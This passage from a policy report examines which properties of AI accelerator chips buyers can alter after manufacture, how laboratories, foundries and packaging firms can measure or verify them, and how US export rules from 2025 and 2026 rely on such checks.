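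Firmware, the low-level code that runs on the device itself, is harder to replace. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain that a chip with secure boot runs only firmware that its manufacturer has signed. Rollback protection also blocks versions numbered below a recorded minimum. It would help with a mistake like Nvidia's only on chips whose owners had installed a newer version.

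Neither feature fully protects a chip from someone who has it in a laboratory, and buyers of exported chips have physical access to them for as long as the chips last. Petrie and Aarne say that secure boot can fail under physical attack. Commercial security features of this kind are typically not built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS.

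Clock speed also depends on firmware, which sets a range within which the chip adjusts to heat and power. This range is why the RTX 4090 could run about 8% faster than its official peak. That margin is much larger than the gap of just over 1% that kept the H20 below the lower-tier threshold. But running faster takes more power and produces more heat, so clock changes alone will not make a slow chip fast.

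### Fuses and disabled links

Makers fix more basic settings with fuses, which are one-time switches on the die that factory equipment sets after testing. Fuses can't easily be reset, but whether they keep a unit disabled depends on the rest of the design. If a fuse controls the circuits directly, a disabled unit should stay off. If firmware controls which units are switched on, different firmware may switch on more of them. In 2010 AMD sold the Radeon HD 6950, a gaming card, with 1,408 of its die's 1,536 arithmetic units enabled, and many owners of early cards soon had all 1,536 running.

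The A800 raised the same question about links. eeNews Europe, citing a Chinese distributor's specification, reported that the A800 has 400 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, which matches eight of the A100's twelve 50 GB/s connections. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the A800 and H800 as basically identical to the unrestricted chips apart from their reduced bandwidth, so the circuits for the other four links are probably still on the A800's die.

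Nvidia said the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the US limit, according to Euronews (2022). It told AI Business that the chip's hardware ensured this (*Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*), but it did not explain how in either statement.

Nvidia's wording matters because the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" a transfer rate of 600 GB/s or more. If a buyer could have programmed the A800 back to 600 GB/s, the chip would have been controlled from the start. But the rule defined a chip's transfer rate as the highest figure the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, and a brochure doesn't usually show whether a limit depends on fuses or firmware.

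A company can also change a chip's claimed figures more easily than the chip itself. Biren, a Chinese startup, reportedly cut the stated transfer rate of its BR100 chip from 640 to 576 GB/s after the rule came out. An engineer there said the rate could be calculated in several ways, according to TechNode (2022). Hackaday found that Biren's website had since listed figures between 448 and 512 GB/s. It also reported that some researchers suspected Biren of disabling parts of the chip that it could later switch back on. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that was to make Biren's chips, couldn't tell whether they complied and suspended its work with the company.

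Once BIS dropped link speed as a test in October 2023, it no longer had to prove that anyone had restored the missing links. The new controls took effect for the A800 and H800 more than three weeks earlier than planned, according to Fortune (2023).

### Memory on the circuit board

A gaming card's main memory sits in separate chips soldered to the circuit board, so a skilled workshop can change how much memory the card has. Workshops in China do this commercially. The RTX 4090 leaves the factory with 24 GB, and dealers resell modified cards with 48 GB. Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration* describes one with the extra memory on its board, which was on sale in Russia for about $4,400.

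The memory upgrade costs about $430 per card, according to a separate report by Tom's Hardware. An RTX 4090 bought at its list price of $1,599 would cost $2,029 in total, while modified cards typically sold for around $3,320 in China. The work takes soldering skill and suitable equipment, and a mistake can ruin a card worth several times as much as the added memory.

TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 modded with 48GB VRAM sells for $3400* shows how one of these cards compares with the original.

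| Property | Original RTX 4090 | Modified card |
|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 24 GB | 48 GB |
| Width of the memory connection | 384 bits | 384 bits |
| Memory bandwidth | About 1 TB/s | Just over 1 TB/s |
| Enabled cores | 16,384 | 16,384 |

The card's memory capacity doubled and nothing else changed. Memory bandwidth is the number of data lines between the die and the memory multiplied by the speed of each line, and the circuits that drive those lines are on the die. The full die has 18,432 cores, and 2,048 of them stayed off, although a workshop that could have switched them on would have had good reason to. This is weak evidence that disabled units are hard to recover, because it comes from a single card and from software that reads what the card reports about itself.

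Extra memory capacity is useful even without extra bandwidth. Llama 3 70B, a larger version of the model discussed earlier, takes up about 35 GB with 4-bit weights, which fits on one 48 GB card but not on a 24 GB one. At 1 TB/s, the modified card could generate at most about 29 tokens per second for one user, because it must read all 35 GB for each token.

TweakTown notes that RTX 4080 cards resold with 32 GB of memory have no factory warranty and that their long-term stability under sustained AI work is unknown. Notebookcheck's *RTX 4090 D with 48 GB and RTX 4080 Super* reports that at least one Chinese cloud provider has nevertheless offered its customers cards with doubled memory. Tom's Hardware's *Upgraded Nvidia RTX 5090 gets 128GB VRAM and $13,000 price tag* describes a card with four times its official memory, but only as a prototype in very limited supply.

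These changes don't affect a card's TPP or memory bandwidth, so its status under the current thresholds would stay the same. A limit on memory capacity would be much easier to get around on a gaming card than on a chip with HBM.

### Memory in the package

HBM needs far more connections than a circuit board can easily provide (an HBM3 stack has 1,024 data lines), so packaging firms usually mount the stacks and the processor on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very fine wiring. Adding or replacing a stack later would require separating bonded parts and joining new ones with the precision of a packaging line. A failed attempt could destroy the processor and the other stacks, so anyone trying this would need a high success rate as well as the right equipment.

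China's repair trade gives some idea of what smaller workshops can do. Around a dozen firms there repair Nvidia's AI chips, mostly H100s, according to two of the firms quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). Tom's Hardware reported that one firm handles about 200 Nvidia products a month and another charges $1,400 to $2,800 per GPU. These firms can fix many faults on the board, but they can't repair a cracked die or an interposer that has separated from the layers next to it.

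If these repair shops can't fix a separated interposer, they probably can't replace HBM reliably either. A large packaging firm with state support would have better equipment, so the shops' limits don't show what a government could do. The firm would also need a supply of HBM, which the December 2024 rule restricts.

The manufacturer can easily change the HBM until the chip is packaged. Nvidia's H200 uses the same GPU design as the H100 but with newer memory, which raised the capacity from 80 to 141 GB and the bandwidth by more than 40% without changing the TPP. The number of memory interfaces is fixed on the die, but the memory's speed and capacity depend on which stacks the packaging firm installs.

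### The die itself

Factories form a chip's transistors in the silicon first and then build the wiring on top of them, so nobody can practically add more transistors to a finished die. To change what the die contains, the maker has to redesign it and order new masks, the patterns used to print the circuits. Hackaday reported that a redesign at Alibaba, which was trying to fit its chips to the 2022 rule, would take many months and millions of dollars. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding a new hardware feature to all leading AI chip designs would take one to four years. A redesigned chip would be a new product that needed its own export classification.

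On-chip memory is also part of the die, and a buyer cannot add more after the chip is made. Each bit of SRAM usually takes six transistors, so the H100's 116 MB of caches and registers account for at least 5.6 billion of its 80 billion transistors, or about 7%.

The number of arithmetic units, the number of memory and link interfaces, and the die area are also permanent. But the rules mostly test speeds, which depend partly on the clock or the attached memory. Performance density, which the Bureau of Industry and Security says it "designed to preempt future workarounds", depends on both the fixed die area and a computing speed that can vary. On-chip memory capacity is a number of bytes, not a speed, so it has the strongest claim to permanence among the properties that directly affect how fast a chip runs AI models.

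### Ways around a limit on on-chip memory

The claim that a property is fixed once a chip is made is strongest for built-in capacity. Makers often sell the same die with different amounts of cache enabled. Nvidia's AD102 die has 96 MB of L2 cache, of which the RTX 4090 uses 72 MB and the RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card, uses all 96 MB. A rule based on enabled capacity could control one card and not the other, as long as the RTX 4090's remaining 24 MB stayed switched off.

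Enabling the whole cache would increase usable capacity by at most a third on the RTX 4090 and a fifth on the H100. The gain might be smaller, since some of the disabled cache may be faulty. A threshold on built-in rather than enabled capacity would avoid the problem.

A manufacturer can add on-chip memory to a processor by bonding a second die of cache to the first, as AMD has done in some products since 2022. The Ryzen 7 5800X, a desktop processor, has 32 MB of L3 cache, the level after L2. The 5800X3D adds a 64 MB cache die on top, for a total of 96 MB. The connections between the two dies are about 9 micrometres apart, and the lower die must be designed with vertical wiring, so a buyer can't stack cache on an ordinary finished processor. But a manufacturer can use one die design for products with very different amounts of on-chip memory.

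Stacking also makes it harder to define on-chip memory. AMD's MI300X, an AI accelerator, has eight compute dies with 4 MB of L2 cache each, stacked on four other dies that hold a total of 256 MB of cache. Counting only the L2 cache would give 32 MB and leave out the 256 MB underneath. A rule that counted all the SRAM in the package would solve this, as long as it also covered cache dies sold separately.

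Software can also reduce the effect of a small cache without changing the hardware. Suppose a program multiplies two very large matrices and keeps a square block of the result, s numbers on each side, in the cache. At each step it fetches s numbers from each matrix, or 2s in all. It uses them to update all s² numbers in the block, which takes s² multiply-accumulates, or 2s² operations. The number of operations for each number fetched is therefore

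2s² ÷ 2s = s

With two-byte numbers, an s × s block allows s ÷ 2 operations per byte. The H100 needs about 300 operations per byte to keep its tensor cores busy, so s must be about 600. A 600 × 600 block holds 360,000 numbers and takes up 0.72 MB of the 50 MB L2 cache. Real programs need much more cache because 132 SMs have to share the work and the chip has to fetch data in advance to avoid delays.

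The side of the largest matrix block that fits in the cache grows with the square root of the cache's size, so halving the cache increases memory traffic by only about 41% in the ideal case. A limit on on-chip memory might therefore restrict large matrix multiplications much less than one would expect from the number of bytes.

The method works because the program reuses each number many times. During decode for a single user, however, the chip uses each weight only once per token, so extra on-chip memory helps mainly if it can hold a large part of the model. *AI Accelerators for Large Language Model Inference* (2025) lists 44 GB of on-chip memory for the Cerebras WSE-3, about 380 times as much as the H100 has, and 900 MB for Graphcore's IPU. Rearranging the work would not let an H100 match the WSE-3 using its caches alone.

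*Whack-a-Chip* (2024) argues that advances in software weaken hardware controls, which it calls "leaky proxies". It says China's biggest hurdle will be writing software that makes good use of its hardware, so these advances take effort. But once better software exists, people can run it on chips sold years earlier, so even a property that nobody can change may become a weaker limit over time.

The name on the chip may be the easiest property to change. Heise's *Counterfeit GeForce graphics cards* describes cards sold as RTX 4090s that probably contained older GPUs. The counterfeiters had allegedly sanded down the chips' surfaces and engraved new markings. The table ranks the properties from hardest to easiest for a buyer to change.

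| Property | Where the maker fixes it | Difficulty of change for a buyer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in on-chip memory | Die, or cache dies stacked at the factory | Practically impossible | The memory cells are part of the silicon, and stacking needs a die designed for it |
| Built-in arithmetic units, memory interfaces and links | Die | Practically impossible | The modified RTX 4090 kept its 384-bit memory connection |
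| HBM capacity and bandwidth | Package | Very hard, with a high risk of destroying the chip | Repair firms can't fix separated interposers |
| Enabled units and cache | Fuses, sometimes firmware | Hard if the circuits obey the fuses directly, easier if firmware decides | Owners unlocked the Radeon HD 6950, but the modified RTX 4090 kept its original core count |
| Link speed | Probably fuses or firmware | Uncertain | Nvidia said the A800 could not be programmed past the limit, but did not explain how |
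| Gaming-card memory capacity | Circuit board | Moderate, at about $430 per card | Workshops resell the RTX 4090 with 48 GB |
| Clock speed | Firmware | Easy within a limited range | An RTX 4090 ran about 8% above its official peak |
| Limits on particular tasks | Driver | Easy once someone has found a way | Miners recovered full speed on Nvidia's limited cards |
| Printed model name | Surface of the chip | Easy | Counterfeiters allegedly re-engraved older GPUs |

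## How can a chip's properties be measured before export?

A laboratory can run test programs on a finished chip or inspect its package and silicon. The tests measure enabled capability, which is only a lower bound on what the maker built in. Physical inspection reveals the built-in capability.

Running tests on a chip can sometimes also reveal disabled parts. AMD's MI210, a data-centre GPU, has 104 working compute units (AMD's equivalent of SMs), but their identification numbers run from 0 to 127, so the die seems to have 128, as Vanecek, Mußbacher and colleagues noted in *MT4G* (2025). This method doesn't work on Nvidia's B200, because software can't detect such differences on that chip.

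### Finding a cache's capacity by timing it

MT4G is a program that the same team, at the Technical University of Munich, wrote to map a GPU's memories automatically. It relies on the pointer-chase test described earlier, and finds the capacity of an L1 cache in five steps:

1. It stores the chain of addresses in an array. The chip can't start one read until it has finished the one before.
2. It reads the whole array once without timing it, to fill the cache.
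3. It reads the array again and records how many clock cycles each read takes.
4. It repeats this with larger arrays, starting at 1 KiB (1,024 bytes) and doubling the size until the delay rises. It then halves the range repeatedly to narrow the search.
5. It tests many sizes within the remaining range, in steps of 32 bytes on an H100, and looks for the size at which the delays change. If stray results appear, it widens the range and tests again.

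The delay rises because an array that is too large for the cache pushes out some of its own entries before the chip returns to them. On the H100, MT4G measured 38 cycles for a read from L1 and 220 for a read from L2. To spot the change, it reduces all the timings for one array size to a single number:

S = √(Σ (r − r_min)²)

Here r is the delay of each read and r_min is the shortest delay at any array size. Suppose the program keeps 100 timings for each size. If every read takes 38 cycles, S is 0. If ten of the reads go to L2, each taking 182 cycles longer, S is √(10 × 182²), or about 576.

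The program then treats each array size as a possible boundary and compares the values of S below it with those above, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. This test finds D, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two groups of numbers. The difference counts as real if D exceeds

d = √(−ln(α ÷ 2) × (n + m) ÷ (2nm))

where n and m are the sizes of the two groups and α is the accepted risk of a false alarm. With 50 values in each group and a 5% risk, D must exceed 0.27. The test makes no assumption about how the delays vary, so one program can handle chips from different makers.

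Vanecek and colleagues ran MT4G on seven Nvidia and three AMD GPUs. A full run took 6 to 14 minutes on the Nvidia chips and about a minute on the AMD ones. The table gives the results for an H100.

| Property | Reference figure | MT4G's figure | Source of MT4G's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 capacity per SM | 256 KB | 238 KiB | Timing |
| L2 capacity | 50 MB | 50 MB | Driver |
| Main memory capacity | 80 GB | 80 GB | Driver |
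| Delay of a read from L2 | 273 cycles | 220 cycles | Timing |
| Delay of a read from main memory | 658 cycles | 843 cycles | Timing |
| Main memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 2.7 TB/s reading, 3.0 TB/s writing | Timing |

The measured L1 capacity is 7% below Nvidia's official figure, but that figure covers the L1 cache and shared memory together, and software settings determine the split. The measurement is therefore probably a better guide to the usable cache than the official figure. A rule limiting L1 capacity would have to specify which split the tester should use.

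The perfect match for L2 is much weaker evidence. MT4G reads the total from the manufacturer's own driver, so the match doesn't independently confirm the manufacturer's claim. On AMD chips, MT4G reads both L2 and L3 capacity from software, and L3 makes up most of the MI300X's on-chip memory.

Timing can measure L2, but the result depends on where the test runs. The 40 MB L2 cache of Nvidia's A100 consists of two 20 MB halves, and each SM can use only one of them. A test that runs on one SM therefore measures 20 MB. MT4G divides the driver's total by the measured size to get the number of halves, so if the driver reported only 20 MB, the program would miss half the cache. To measure the total without relying on the driver, a laboratory would have to run the test from SMs attached to both halves.

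For the small caches that MT4G times itself, Vanecek and colleagues found results equal or close to the reference figures on all ten GPUs. Three other tests each gave no usable result on one GPU. One of these failed because the team could reach its MI300X only through a virtual machine, which hid the chip's layout. An export laboratory would have the chip itself and wouldn't face that problem. The team didn't have access to a Blackwell chip, so MT4G's accuracy on that generation is unknown.

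### Measuring speed and memory size

MT4G measures memory bandwidth by starting as many threads as the chip can hold and having each one read 16 bytes at a time from a different place. It then divides the bytes moved by the time taken. On the H100, this gave 82% of the official bandwidth for reads and 89% for writes. The official figure is a theoretical maximum that real programs don't quite reach.

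Different programs can produce very different measurements. MT4G measured about 4.8 TB/s for reads from the H100's L2 cache, while Luo and colleagues measured about 8 TB/s on the H800, even though the H800 has fewer active SMs.

A test of computing speed works in a similar way. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations. With n = 32,768, that is 70 trillion operations, which an H100 running at its 16-bit peak would finish in 71 milliseconds. If the test takes 100 milliseconds, the chip can do at least 704 trillion operations per second. Heat, a power limit or poor software may explain why it falls short of the peak. Results from the earlier tests of an H800 and an RTX 4090 ranged from 63% to 108% of the official peak.

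Measuring interconnect bandwidth takes more equipment. The tester has to connect the chip to other GPUs that can send and receive data as fast as it can, then load every link in both directions at once.

Memory capacity is much simpler to measure. A program can fill the whole memory with data that doesn't repeat and read it back. If the chip has less memory than it reports, some of the data will come back wrong. But this test also misses disabled memory. For example, the H200's six HBM stacks hold 144 GB in total, but buyers can use only 141 GB.

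### Inspecting the package and the die

An X-ray shows the number and size of the dies and memory stacks in a package without damaging the chip, but the image needs interpretation. An H100, for example, has six blocks beside the processor, but only five are working memory. The sixth is a blank that keeps the package level.

Counting memory stacks can help set a maximum on memory bandwidth, which a benchmark can't do. The H200's six stacks have 1,024 data lines each, or 6,144 in all. Each line carries 6.25 gigabits per second at the official bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, and would have to carry about 8.5 to reach 6,500 GB/s. A laboratory that counts the stacks and measures the speed of the lines can therefore calculate the highest bandwidth the chip can reach at that line speed.

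Die area is the easiest built-in property to measure. If the H100's die were square, each side would be about 28.5 millimetres, and an error of 0.1 millimetres in each measurement would change the area by only 0.7%. The H20's performance density was about 9% below the threshold that applied to it, so an error of that size wouldn't have moved it across the threshold. But performance density counts only dies with non-planar transistors. To check the type of transistor, an examiner has to cut through a die and look at it under an electron microscope.

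On-chip memory requires a photograph of the die. The transistors of a modern AI chip face the package, so the laboratory normally has to remove the die and strip away its wiring, which destroys the chip. SRAM then appears as dense, regular blocks that stand out from the less orderly circuits around them. The examiner can estimate how much memory these blocks hold:

capacity in bits = area of the blocks × share filled by memory cells ÷ area of one cell

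The smallest memory cell in TSMC's 5-nanometre generation, which includes the H100's process, covers about 0.021 square micrometres. At that size, the 60 MB of L2 cache on the full die would need at least 10.6 square millimetres, just over 1% of the die. The cache blocks take up more space than this because they also contain circuits for reading and writing. If the cells fill 60% of a block and the examiner assumes 50%, the estimated capacity will be a sixth too low.

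Combining die photographs with timing tests reduces this error. The H100 has 50 MB of L2 cache and five of its six HBM connections enabled. If a photograph showed six equal groups of L2 blocks and a timing test found 50 MB, the examiner could infer that each group holds 10 MB and that the die has 60 MB in total, the figure NVIDIA publishes.

All chips of one design come from the same masks, so a laboratory needs to destroy only one or two to measure the design. It can then X-ray the rest of the batch and run tests on them to check that they match. A chip factory can get much of the same information from design files before packaging.

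### How the properties compare

| Property | Method | Ease | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die area | X-ray, or direct measurement of an exposed die | Easy | High, with an error of about 1% |
| Co-packaged memory capacity | Fill the memory and read it back | Easy | High for enabled capacity |
| Enabled on-chip memory | Access-time test | Easy for L1, moderate for L2 and L3 | High for L1; for larger caches it depends on knowing how the chip divides them |
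| Built-in on-chip memory | Die photograph | Hard, and destroys a chip | Moderate, better with a timing test as a check |
| Memory bandwidth | Streaming test | Easy | A lower bound, 82% to 89% of the official figure on an H100 |
| TPP | Matrix multiplication | Moderate | A lower bound that depends heavily on software |
| Interconnect bandwidth | Load all links at once | Hard, needs several chips | A lower bound |

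Capacities and areas can be measured more reliably because the results don't depend on how well the test program uses the chip. On-chip memory capacity has this advantage too, but measuring all of it takes more work than measuring die area, and nobody appears to have published a test that does so independently for a large accelerator.

### The laboratory test in the January 2026 rule

Before chips below the January 2026 limits of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB/s can go to China or Macau, an independent laboratory must check every shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security set four conditions for the laboratory:

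- It must have its headquarters in the United States, and no company based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country may control it.
- It must do the testing in the customs territory of the United States.
- It must have no financial stake in the exporter, the buyer or anyone else in the deal, and may earn only its testing fee.
- It must have the expertise to check the exporter's technical claims.

The exporter chooses the laboratory, gives BIS its name and address, and submits the laboratory's certificate before shipping. The exporter also pays the fee, so a laboratory that wants more work has some reason to be lenient. BIS can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason. Every exporter using that laboratory then loses access to case-by-case review until it chooses another laboratory. The rule doesn't prescribe a test method or a required accuracy.

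The applicant must declare five properties, and the laboratory must specifically confirm four of them.

| Property | Laboratory must confirm it by name? |
|---|---|
| TPP | Yes |
| Total DRAM bandwidth | Yes |
| Interconnect bandwidth | Yes |
| Co-packaged DRAM capacity | Yes |
| Peak power consumption at maximum TPP | No |

The laboratory must also certify that the technical description in the application is accurate, a requirement that could cover power. The rule's notes define the two kinds of bandwidth but not memory capacity, so it is unclear whether an H200 counts as having 141 GB or 144 GB. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the tests would verify a chip's "performance and security", but the rule lists no security property for the laboratory to check.

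### Confirming a maximum

The laboratory has to confirm that the four properties are "at or below" the declared figures. This requires an upper bound on each property, but running tests gives a lower bound. If a test measured 82% of true memory bandwidth, as on the H100, a chip with 7,900 GB/s would appear to have less than 6,500 GB/s.

The laboratory can calculate a maximum for TPP from the number of enabled units, the work each does per clock cycle and the top clock speed. The precision needed depends on the chip. AMD's MI325X is 81 points below the TPP ceiling, so a clock speed 0.4% higher than declared would put it over. The H200 could run almost a third faster and stay below the ceiling.

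Disabled units also matter, because turning them on can push a chip over the TPP limit. Nvidia's H200 would have a TPP of about 17,270 with all 144 SMs on its die enabled, still well under the limit. AMD's MI325X uses 304 of its 320 compute units, and enabling all of them would raise its TPP to about 22,020, which is over the limit. A laboratory that tests only enabled capability can certify both chips, but the MI325X's certification is valid only as long as its disabled units stay off.

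A reference chip would help with all of these measurements. The rule covers only products already on sale in the United States, so a laboratory could buy the same model there and run identical tests on it and the chip to be exported. Poor software would slow both equally, so any difference between them would need another explanation. The rule neither requires nor forbids this comparison.

### How many chips to test

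The rule allows the laboratory to test a representative sample of a batch instead of every chip, but it sets no sample size. Covington (2026), a law firm, reads the requirement as covering either all the chips or a representative subset.

Suppose that a share f of the chips in a large batch doesn't match the application. One randomly chosen chip will match with probability 1 − f, and n chips will all match with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one bad chip is therefore

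1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

To be 95% sure of finding one, the laboratory needs the smallest n for which (1 − f)ⁿ is no more than 0.05.

| Share of bad chips | Sample for 95% confidence | Sample for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad chip, a laboratory needs to test about 3 ÷ f chips, where f is the fraction of the batch that is bad. The size of the batch makes little difference unless the batch is small. When 1% of the chips are bad, the laboratory needs to test 294 chips from a batch of 10,000 and 258 from a batch of 1,000.

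Testing 299 chips one after another would take about 70 hours at 14 minutes per chip. A laboratory that could test eight at a time would need about nine hours, plus installation time. A sample of this size is practical for a shipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

The formula assumes that the test detects every bad chip. If it detects only 80% of them, the effective f falls from 1% to 0.8%, and the required sample grows from 299 to 373. If a bad chip gives exactly the same results as a good one, no sample is large enough. The formula also assumes that the laboratory picks chips at random from the whole shipment. The rule lets the laboratory choose the sample, which helps, but it specifies a representative sample rather than a random one.

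Sample size matters most if someone has mixed different chips into a shipment. If the manufacturer has understated the speed of every chip, an accurate test of one is enough to reveal it.

### Testing so far, and the tariff

A Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by late February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that by May the department had approved about ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia hadn't delivered any chips.

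Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress on July 14 that shipments of Nvidia's H200 chips to China had begun but that the number was "very few", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). He also said the conditions for approval included whether the chips performed to their specifications, according to *엔비디아 H200 중국 출하 시작* in the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that a limited number of the chips had arrived in China.

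If the exporters followed the rule, a laboratory certified these shipments. But the accounts of Kessler's testimony include no laboratory name or test results. The certificates go to BIS, and Kessler said the list of H200 applications he had given Congress was confidential, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the testing was.

Several critics think the test exists largely to bring the chips into the United States. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Sending the chips to an American laboratory makes them imports, so the government can charge its 25% tariff before they leave for China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the requirement this way, as does *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* from IAPS, an AI policy think tank. IAPS doubts that the arrangement would survive a legal challenge.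 It estimates that the tariff could raise at most $6.75 billion, or about $7,500 for each of the roughly 900,000 chips it thinks the rule would allow.

The rule's design supports this reading. Exports from outside the United States still face a presumption of denial, so a chip tested by an equally good laboratory in Taiwan wouldn't qualify. A laboratory's location doesn't change what a benchmark measures, but BIS can more easily supervise one in the United States. Requiring US testing may also have put off some buyers. According to Engadget, the Chinese government reportedly worries that chips passing through US territory could have hidden vulnerabilities.

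CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) considers most of the rule's safeguards almost impossible to enforce, but sees the laboratory as an independent check that the chips match the application. Even simple tests would catch a serious mismatch, such as B200s shipped in place of H200s. The B200 has a TPP of 36,000 and a memory bandwidth of 8 TB/s. A test that reached only 63% of its peak computing speed would still measure a TPP of about 22,700, and one that reached 82% of its peak bandwidth would measure about 6,560 GB/s, both over the rule's limits. If one chip in 20 were a B200, a random sample of 59 would include at least one B200 about 95% of the time.

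## What can chip factories and packaging firms check?

The companies that build a chip already have most of the information that a laboratory would have to work out by testing the finished product. They also see more than a customs officer, who gets a closed box and some papers. A foundry, which makes dies to other companies' designs, prints each die from a layout file that records the shape and position of every transistor and wire. A packaging firm (OSAT, for "outsourced semiconductor assembly and test") then receives the bare dies, joins them to each other or to memory stacks, and seals the package.

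| Property | Foundry | Packaging firm | Customs officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | Knows it | Relies on the foundry or customer | Relies on the papers |
| Die area | Exact, from the layout | Can measure the bare die | Needs an X-ray |
| Transistor count | Can count from the layout | Can estimate from area and process | Can't check |
| Built-in on-chip memory | Can find it in the layout | Can't check directly | Can't check |
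| Number of dies in the package | Only if it also packages | Knows it | Needs an X-ray |
| Whether HBM is attached | Only if it also packages | Knows it | Needs an X-ray |
| Which units are switched off | Only if it also tests | Knows it if it does the final test | Can't check |

A foundry's contract with its customer may forbid it to analyse the design file, as the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in January 2025. Even with the file, a chip's performance is hard to judge. The layout doesn't determine the clock speed, for example. A foundry that ships bare dies also can't tell from the silicon who will package them, or with what.

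### The TSMC dies in Huawei's accelerators

Since 2020 US rules have barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei without a licence. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found a die made by TSMC in a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator. According to press reports, it matched a die that TSMC was making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC alerted the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied doing any business with Huawei. CSIS, citing government officials, later put the number of such dies at more than 2 million.

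TSMC had the layout, die area and process for every one of those dies, but it evidently didn't know what they would be used for. Proof of their use came from a physical teardown after they had reached Huawei.

BIS didn't name the case in the foundry rule it issued three months later, but it wrote that the risk of designers misrepresenting their chips was "not hypothetical". That month it also added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to the Entity List, which restricts what listed companies can buy.

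### The January 2025 rule

Before 2025, foundries had only an October 2023 warning from BIS to go by, which told them to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also meet the 3A090 thresholds, and that the warning did not help foundries with those chips. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have a packaging firm build it into something more powerful.

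The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore reversed the burden of proof. Its January 2025 rule works as follows:

1. The foundry or packaging firm checks whether the die is an advanced logic chip. It is one if the process is at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below, or if the transistors are non-planar.
2. If so, the firm must presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centres, whatever the customer says.
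3. The firm can overcome the presumption with an attestation, but only from a party that BIS accepts.
4. Without one, the firm must follow all the licence requirements for 3A090.a.

The presumption binds only foundries and packaging firms. A shop selling a finished laptop doesn't have to presume anything about its processor.

| Who attests | What they attest | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The designer | TPP and performance density are outside 3A090.a | BIS has approved the designer by name, or it counts as "authorized" |
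| The foundry | The final package is under the transistor limit | The foundry packages the die itself, outside Macau and arms-embargoed countries |
| The packaging firm | The final package is under the transistor limit | BIS has approved the packaging firm by name |

The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. The list of approved packaging firms had 24, including TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which also run foundries. An authorized designer had to be headquartered in Taiwan or in a country that the United States treats as an export-control partner, and could not have a parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. It also had to give the foundry information about itself and its chips. The foundry sent this information to BIS every quarter, along with the product names and quantities sold.

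The designer attests to performance, which the control list's criteria are based on. The foundry and packaging firm attest to a transistor count because they can check it. BIS called the manufacturing process "immediately verifiable by the foundry" and said the foundry and packaging firm could together verify the transistor count.

The limit depends on the year and on whether the package contains HBM.

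| Shipment completed in | With HBM | Without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | No higher limit given |
| 2029 or later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

HBM therefore makes no difference to the limit until January 2027. The gap in 2028 looks like a drafting mistake, since read literally, the limit would fall back to 30 billion transistors for that year. A clearer mistake in the same note is a paragraph under which firms should presume that a chip is controlled if its package has *fewer* than 30 billion transistors, whereas BIS's explanation of the rule uses "exceeding".

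### Estimating the transistor count

The rule gives foundries and packaging firms two methods. The quick one is a multiplication:

approximate transistor count = transistor density of the process × die area

The density is the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. The rule doesn't list densities, but analysts have estimated peak figures for TSMC's processes.

| TSMC process | Peak density, transistors per mm² | Die area at which the estimate reaches 30 billion |
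|---|---|---|
| 16 nanometres | About 29 million | About 1,030 mm² |
| 7 nanometres | About 91 million | About 330 mm² |
| 5 nanometres | About 138 million | About 217 mm² |

A lithography machine can print a die of at most about 858 square millimetres in one exposure, so no single die on the 16-nanometre process can reach the limit. A 100-square-millimetre die on the 5-nanometre process comes to 13.8 billion transistors and also passes easily. For the H100, whose process belongs to the 5-nanometre generation, the estimate is

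138 million × 814 = 112 billion

Nvidia's count is 80 billion transistors. The estimate is 40% too high because real designs never pack the whole die at peak density. BIS accepts this error because if the estimate is below the limit, the true count should be too.

Borderline chips need the slower method, in which the firm runs standard design-checking software on the layout file. For a 250-square-millimetre die on the 5-nanometre process, the quick estimate is 34.5 billion transistors, which is over the limit. If the die had the same transistor density as the H100, the true count would be about 24.6 billion, and the layout check would show that the chip is under the limit.

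The quick method can also underestimate the transistor count when a foundry applies the logic density to a chip that is mostly on-chip memory, because SRAM packs transistors more tightly than logic does. A six-transistor cell of 0.021 square micrometres has a density of 286 million transistors per square millimetre, so a die with 60% of its area under such cells would have about 171 million per square millimetre from the cells alone.

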